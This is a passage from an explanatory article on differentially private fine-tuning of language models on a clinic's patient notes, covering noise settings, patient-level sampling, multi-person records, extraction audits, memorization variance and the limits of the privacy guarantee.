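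- Each patient enters a step with probability 1/8, which gives about 1,000 patients per batch. The program averages the gradients of a patient's notes and clips that average to C = 1.
- Training takes 200 steps.

The first row of the table gives the noise for these settings, and each of the other rows changes one setting. The values of σ are approximate, and a real run would need a privacy accountant.

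| Settings | σ | Noise-batch ratio | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 2.3 | 0.0023 | 4.7 |
| Protect one note, with 6,250 notes per step | 2.3 | 0.00037 | 0.75 |
| Train all 7 billion parameters | 2.3 | 0.0023 | 190 |
| 80 patients per step | 0.7 | 0.009 | 18 |
| All 8,000 patients in every step | 17 | 0.0021 | 4.3 |
| C = 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 2.4 |
| ε = 1 | 7.6 | 0.0076 | 16 |
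| ε = 8 | 1.4 | 0.0014 | 2.9 |
| 800 steps | 4.3 | 0.0043 | 8.8 |

### The clinic's decisions

The choice of privacy unit comes first because it determines what ε means. If the clinic protects single notes and samples one-eighth of them, σ stays at 2.3, but the program divides the noise by 6,250 notes instead of 1,000 patients. Protecting patients therefore makes the noise vector 6.25 times as long, a factor equal to the average number of notes per patient.

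The weaker, per-note guarantee gives little protection to a patient with many notes. If ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for one note, the general rule for groups of records gives a δ above 1 for a patient with five or more notes, so it guarantees that patient nothing.

Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA would make the noise vector 41 times as long without changing the noise-batch ratio.

Larger batches reduce the noise, but with diminishing returns. Going from 80 patients per step to 1,000 cuts the noise to about a quarter. Going from 1,000 to all 8,000 would take eight times as much computation and reduce the noise by less than a tenth, because σ rises almost as fast as the batch size.

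Halving the clipping threshold C halves the noise, but this helps only if many patients' average gradients are shorter than the old threshold. The clinic can save privacy budget by tuning C on public text where possible.

Lowering ε from 4 to 1 makes the noise vector added at each step more than three times as long. Quadrupling the number of steps at the same ε nearly doubles its length. Over the whole run, the sum of a steady gradient would be four times as large and the total noise about 3.7 times as large, so a longer run gains little from averaging.

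With the starting settings, the noise in each step is at least 4.7 times as long as the signal. Over 200 steps, a gradient of length 1 that never changed direction would add up to a length of 200, while the noise would add up to about 66. The clinic's run is therefore plausible with LoRA, though real gradients are less steady.

### Sampling notes or sampling patients

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, compared two ways to protect everything one person contributed. Here is how each would work for the clinic.

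When sampling by note, the trainer first keeps at most G notes per patient and discards the rest. Each training step then draws a random batch of B notes, clips each note's gradient, and adds enough noise to hide all G notes of one patient.

In patient-level sampling, each training step draws a random batch of M patients. It averages the gradients of up to G notes for each patient, clips each patient's average, and adds enough noise to hide any one patient.

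The noise on each parameter of the average gradient has standard deviation

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{notes}}\,C_{\text{notes}}}{B} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\sigma_{\text{patients}}\,C_{\text{patients}}}{M}$$

The two thresholds can differ because an average of several gradients is usually shorter than the individual gradients. If a patient's four notes have unrelated gradients of equal length, their average is half as long. The clinic can then use a lower threshold without clipping more of what patients have in common. If all four gradients point the same way, their average is as long as each of them.

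Sampling individual notes used to seem impractical because, for a fixed δ, the general group rule makes ε grow exponentially with a patient's number of notes, G. Charles and colleagues calculated the privacy loss exactly, using the fact that the number of a patient's notes in a batch follows a binomial distribution and rarely reaches G. Calculated this way, ε grows almost linearly with G. Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier methods had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

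Suppose half the clinic's patients have at least four notes and the rest average two. A cap of four keeps 24,000 notes. Sampling one-eighth of them gives B = 3,000 and σ of about 8.5, so the noise-batch ratio is 0.0028 at C = 1. Sampling 1,000 patients, with up to four notes each, takes the same computation and gives a ratio of 0.0023. Sampling notes gives a higher ratio because the noise must hide a patient with four notes, even though many have fewer. If every patient had exactly four, sampling notes would give 0.0021 and be slightly better at equal thresholds.

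Charles and colleagues tested both methods on a language model with 350 million parameters, using two datasets. One had 136 million posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. The other was CC-News, with 708,241 articles from 8,759 websites, where each website counted as one user. They removed text that overlapped with these datasets from the pretraining data.

On Stack Overflow, sampling users was at least as good as sampling examples in every setting, and its lead was largest at small ε and with more computation. On CC-News, sampling users was better in many settings. The paper reports this advantage at small ε, but the later summary by Ganesh and Charles lists small ε as an exception. Models fine-tuned with either method outperformed the pretrained model. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared similar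 methods using LoRA, and Charles and colleagues describe its findings as broadly similar to theirs.

The main CC-News results use noise calculated as if the dataset had ten times its actual number of users. Charles and colleagues also repeated the comparison with 7,417 users, close to the clinic's 8,000 patients. Across the user counts they tried, adding computation benefited user-level sampling more than example-level sampling, while adding users benefited example-level sampling more. This favours sampling by patient for the clinic, which can buy more computation but can't add patients.

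They also give rules for choosing G. If the developer samples notes, the median number of notes per patient works well. If the developer samples patients, they compare doubling M with doubling G and choose whichever reduces the noise more. For the clinic, going from 1,000 to 2,000 patients per step lowers the noise-batch ratio by only about 6%, while averaging twice as many notes per patient could allow a threshold up to 29% lower. The clinic should therefore use more notes from each patient before it samples more patients.

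In these experiments, Charles and colleagues shuffled the data and went through it in order, but calculated ε as if each batch were an independent random draw. This shortcut would be unsafe for the clinic, because shuffling can give worse privacy than the calculation implies. Charles and colleagues warn against reporting such guarantees for sensitive data.

### Records that concern several people

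A note in a mother's medical file may mention her daughter's epilepsy. If the daughter is also a patient, protecting all the notes in her own file doesn't cover the one in her mother's. Email has the same problem, because a message can reveal as much about the recipient as about the sender.

Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, attach to each record a list of everyone it concerns. They then distinguish three guarantees:

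- *Example-level privacy* protects the content of one record.
- *Fixed-graph privacy* protects the content of every record that lists a given person. The lists themselves stay the same in both datasets being compared.
- *Node privacy* also protects the fact that the person appears in the lists at all, by comparing datasets with and without all of that person's records.

Ganesh and colleagues chose fixed-graph privacy because no known method for node privacy is practical even for models of modest size. Under their guarantee, replacing the text of every email that Alice sent or received would barely change the distribution of trained models. The guarantee doesn't formally hide who wrote to whom, although the researchers think a realistic attack on that information is unlikely.

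Averaging each person's gradients doesn't work when one record can belong to several people. The developer instead selects a subset of records in which nobody appears more than k times, then adds enough noise to hide k records. In one example, five emails link four people, and the developer can choose three emails so that nobody appears in more than two.

Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard in general (NP-hard). A simple greedy method adds records as long as nobody exceeds the limit, and it was competitive with more elaborate methods in most of the reported experiments. But it favours records that concern few people. With a clinic's records, it would tend to drop notes about families, which may be the most informative about inherited disease.

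The method also assumes that someone has already listed the people each record concerns. Email headers supply most of that information, but a clinical note may refer only to "her sister". A relative missing from the list gets only the protection given to a single note.

### What attackers recover from fine-tuned models

The November 2026 audit by Noor and colleagues included repeated phone numbers and email addresses. It is directly relevant to the clinic because a patient's phone number may appear in all of that patient's notes.

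A separate test with Gemma-2-2B, which used the same 50 values at each frequency, showed that repetition itself caused the leakage. The model reproduced none of the values after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty.

With clipping alone, the extraction rate for LLaMA-3.2-1B fell from 64.4% to almost zero for values repeated ten times, but it was still 38.7% for values repeated twenty times. Although VaultGemma was pretrained with differential privacy, its extraction rate was about 45% for values repeated fifty times, with or without clipping.

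Adding noise stopped all extraction at ε = 3, 5 and 8. At ε = 5, sampling ten answers for each value also extracted nothing.

One reason the private models didn't reveal these secrets may be that they learned little overall. VaultGemma's accuracy at sorting news by topic fell from 88.7% to 47.8% at ε = 5. A better-tuned private run would learn more from the notes and might also reveal more.

The audit also shows why the clinic should test extraction directly. Noor and colleagues checked how well common privacy scores predicted which training values the model would reproduce. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, a score based on the loss reached 0.69 and a recent membership inference attack only 0.54.

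### The same ε with different amounts of memorization

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned models with many combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps, setting σ for each combination to give the same ε. They trained GPT-2 on 33,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 on invented author profiles. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement on the task, to exclude any that revealed nothing because they hadn't learned anything.

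These models still differed greatly. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2 7B named the correct genre for over 80% of the authors when asked, while others did so for very few. The variation grew with ε, model size, dataset size, and how often a secret was restated in the data. It was larger for full fine-tuning than for LoRA.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which at ε = 8 allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 3,000. The experiment with the widest variation also paraphrased the author profiles, so the same fact appeared in several records while the guarantee covered only one. Patient-level privacy would fix this by covering all of a patient's records together, but a large ε would still allow those records to change the probability of an outcome by a large factor.

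The learning rate had the strongest effect on memorization, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. Increasing any of the three raised it. This puts the clinic in a difficult position, because private training usually works best with large batches, high learning rates and many steps. Hu and colleagues suggest these rules for choosing among models that are accurate enough:

- With the same learning rate and the same total number of examples processed, prefer larger batches and fewer steps.
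- If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.
- If one run has no setting higher than another and at least one lower, prefer that run.

A selection procedure built on these rules chose models that memorized much less than the most accurate model did. The privacy accountant can't be used to make this choice, because its calculation of ε doesn't include the learning rate.

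The results also make it harder to set a standard. If a regulator tests one model at ε = 4 and finds little leakage, another model at ε = 4, or even at ε = 3, may leak more. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limits on both the formal guarantee and the measured leakage wherever the risks are well defined.

### Proven and measured leakage

An audit turns an attack into a lower bound on ε. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record and some without it. Suppose the attack flags a fraction t of the models trained with the record and a fraction f of those trained without it. Then, apart from sampling error,

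$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \ln\frac{t-\delta}{f}$$

If an attack flags 50% of the first set and 1% of the second, ε must be at least 3.9. If the accountant's value is 4, the upper bound it proves is almost tight.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that some audits of DP-SGD have reached values within about 30% of the proven bound, even when the auditor saw only the final model. Noor and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, did no better than guessing. The results differ mainly because a typical auditor plants an unusual or mislabelled example that is especially easy to detect, while Noor and colleagues used ordinary contact details. The formal bound may therefore be loose for most patients but nearly exact for the most unusual one.

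Modi and colleagues propose a way to lower measured leakage without changing the privacy proof. Their method periodically scores the training records, for example by gradient length, and stops using those with the highest scores. Each score must depend only on the record and the model, which is already private.

This filtering keeps the same guarantee because two datasets that differ by one record still differ by at most one record afterwards. For example, if one dataset has scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3 and the other has 7, 5 and 3, removing the top score from each leaves 7, 5 and 3 in the first and 5 and 3 in the second.

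When Modi and colleagues tested filtering on image classifiers, standard audits that planted unusual images measured an ε close to zero after filtering, with a negligible loss of accuracy. This shows resistance to the attacks they tried, but they say it does not guarantee resistance to others. They also found that the harm to minority groups was mild when those groups were large enough or filtering removed few records. In clinical data, the highest-scoring notes would probably describe rare conditions, so filtering could remove the cases most needed for training.

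### What private models fail to learn

Private fine-tuning on patients' notes is worthwhile only if the model still learns from them. Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-J models trained with differential privacy learned few new facts from Wikipedia. When these models wrote about unfamiliar subjects, they made false statements in place of the facts they had not learned.

Human readers confirmed this on 30 articles about AI. Among articles that an automated checker had rated more accurate, readers found support in the source for 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's, even at ε = 16. Among those rated less accurate, they found support for 19% and 9%.

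One likely reason is that private training spreads probability over more next tokens, which makes wrong ones more likely. Perplexity isn't a reliable measure of this problem. On many science topics, the private model had lower perplexity, but the non-private model produced more accurate articles overall.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε of 13 or less the model learned none of them. They tested only five facts at each frequency. They also used the same clipping threshold throughout, and better settings might reduce the number of appearances needed. The noise caused the failure at 60 appearances. The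 guarantee itself doesn't require that failure, because it hides only one record.

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with LoRA on conversations between doctors and patients. Noise was added separately in each of three training stages: imitating doctors' replies, training a reward model to prefer those replies to a non-expert's, and adjusting the chatbot to earn higher rewards. The total ε is the sum of the values for the three stages.

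| Model | Perplexity | PubMedQA accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.3 | 55.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only, no privacy | 20.0 | 64.2% | 52.6% |
| Imitation only, ε = 7 | 24.3 | 55.0% | 5.8% |
| All three stages, ε = 1 | 25.3 | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| All three stages, ε = 7 | 24.5 | 54.6% | 4.6% |

Private training achieved most of the possible improvement in perplexity, which measures how well each model predicts the doctors' replies. It achieved none on PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". The original model tended to answer "yes", and private training failed to correct this. Bhujel attributes the private models' tendency to the noise, but the tendency was stronger in the original model.

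Three other language models gave the chatbot with all three stages an overall score of 2.86 at ε = 7, compared with 2.40 for the non-private imitation model. They rated qualities such as safety, empathy and conciseness, so the private chatbot's higher score may reflect a better manner rather than more medical knowledge. Bhujel used batches of 16 to 64 examples, which is very small for private training, and larger batches might have narrowed the gap on PubMedQA.

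The study provides little evidence of how much the noise reduced leakage. Six membership attacks did barely better than guessing against both the private and the non-private models, and no model reproduced any of 25 planted strings. The privacy guarantee also covers individual training examples, not patients.

Given these results, a model trained privately on the clinic's notes can probably pick up their format and tone. It is much less likely to learn an uncommon drug interaction from a handful of cases, and it may invent an answer if a doctor asks about one.

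### Is the pretraining data really public?

The clinic's plan depends on a model already trained on a large part of the internet. In 2022, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini objected to this approach in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. Tramèr had co-written two of the papers that made the approach popular.

Their main objection is that publicly accessible text on the internet can still be private. They describe a man, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 had memorized from a document he submitted to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertised the result as private, Peter W. might type his name and see the model complete his number. The company could truthfully reply that the guarantee covers only the messages. Few people would accept that answer, and some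 might stop trusting differential privacy where it does protect them, as in a census.

One could reply that the harm happened when somebody published the number, but Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini answer that a model can spread it to people who would never have found the document. They also note that educating the public about what the guarantee covers would be difficult, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy without having to distinguish two classes of data.

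The most direct solution is to make pretraining private as well. Google did this with VaultGemma, which is considerably less accurate as a result. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also suggest pretraining on carefully selected text or on data from people who have agreed to this use. When they wrote, it was unclear whether such data would be enough to train a strong model.

Their second objection is to the evidence that private fine-tuning works. Many experiments treat CIFAR-10 as the private dataset, but all ten of its categories also appear in ImageNet, a common pretraining dataset. OpenAI's CLIP model classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any of its training images, which amounts to ε = 0. A good score may therefore come from pretraining and be little evidence that a model can learn from private data. The same concern applies to the film reviews and restaurant descriptions in the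 language experiments, because similar text is common on the web.

Public pretraining may help less with medical data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini cite an image model that did well on everyday photographs but scored only 59.6% on a medical test, slightly better than guessing. But a later version of their paper also cites researchers who pretrained on public images, fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private results. The researchers did not train a model from random weights for comparison, so it's unclear how much the public images helped.

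In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' 2026 study, pretraining on other X-rays worked better than pretraining on everyday photographs, which suggests that similarity still matters. For text, Ramesh and colleagues avoided the overlap by using newer articles, and found only small gains. The clinic should therefore test the model on its own recent notes both before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise, it may credit private training with skills the model already had.

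The third objection is that the best pretrained models are too large to run on a user's own device. People would have to send their data to an outside company to use a model that protects somebody else's data. This is less of a problem for the clinic, which could run a 7-billion-parameter model on its own server, and Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini acknowledge that small models have improved since 2022. The problem would return if only a much larger model were good enough.

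### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy limits what the trained model reveals about the training notes, but it doesn't protect notes that a doctor pastes into a prompt. If the model can't learn a patient's medication from differentially private training, the clinic has to supply it in the prompt when asking for a draft, and the model may repeat it in the answer. The program may also store the prompt in a log or send it to an outside provider. The clinic therefore needs access controls and storage rules for prompts and answers, whatever value of ε it used in training.

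The guarantee also doesn't restrict who sees the notes during training. Staff, contractors and a cloud provider may have access to them before the program adds any noise. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system in October 2026 whose privacy guarantees outsiders can verify, even though much of the computation takes place on a central server. Such systems address a different risk from the one ε measures.

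The model can also reveal facts about patients as a group. If the notes show that a local factory's workers often develop asthma, the model may learn this, and an insurer could apply it to a worker who has never visited the clinic. Differential privacy permits such conclusions because removing any one patient's notes would barely change them.

The guarantee weakens each time the clinic reuses the same notes. If it trains a new model next year at ε = 4 and includes this year's patients, their total ε is 8 under basic composition. Releasing both models to the same people would let an attacker compare the two. Before the first run, the clinic should decide how many versions it expects to train and divide the privacy budget among them.
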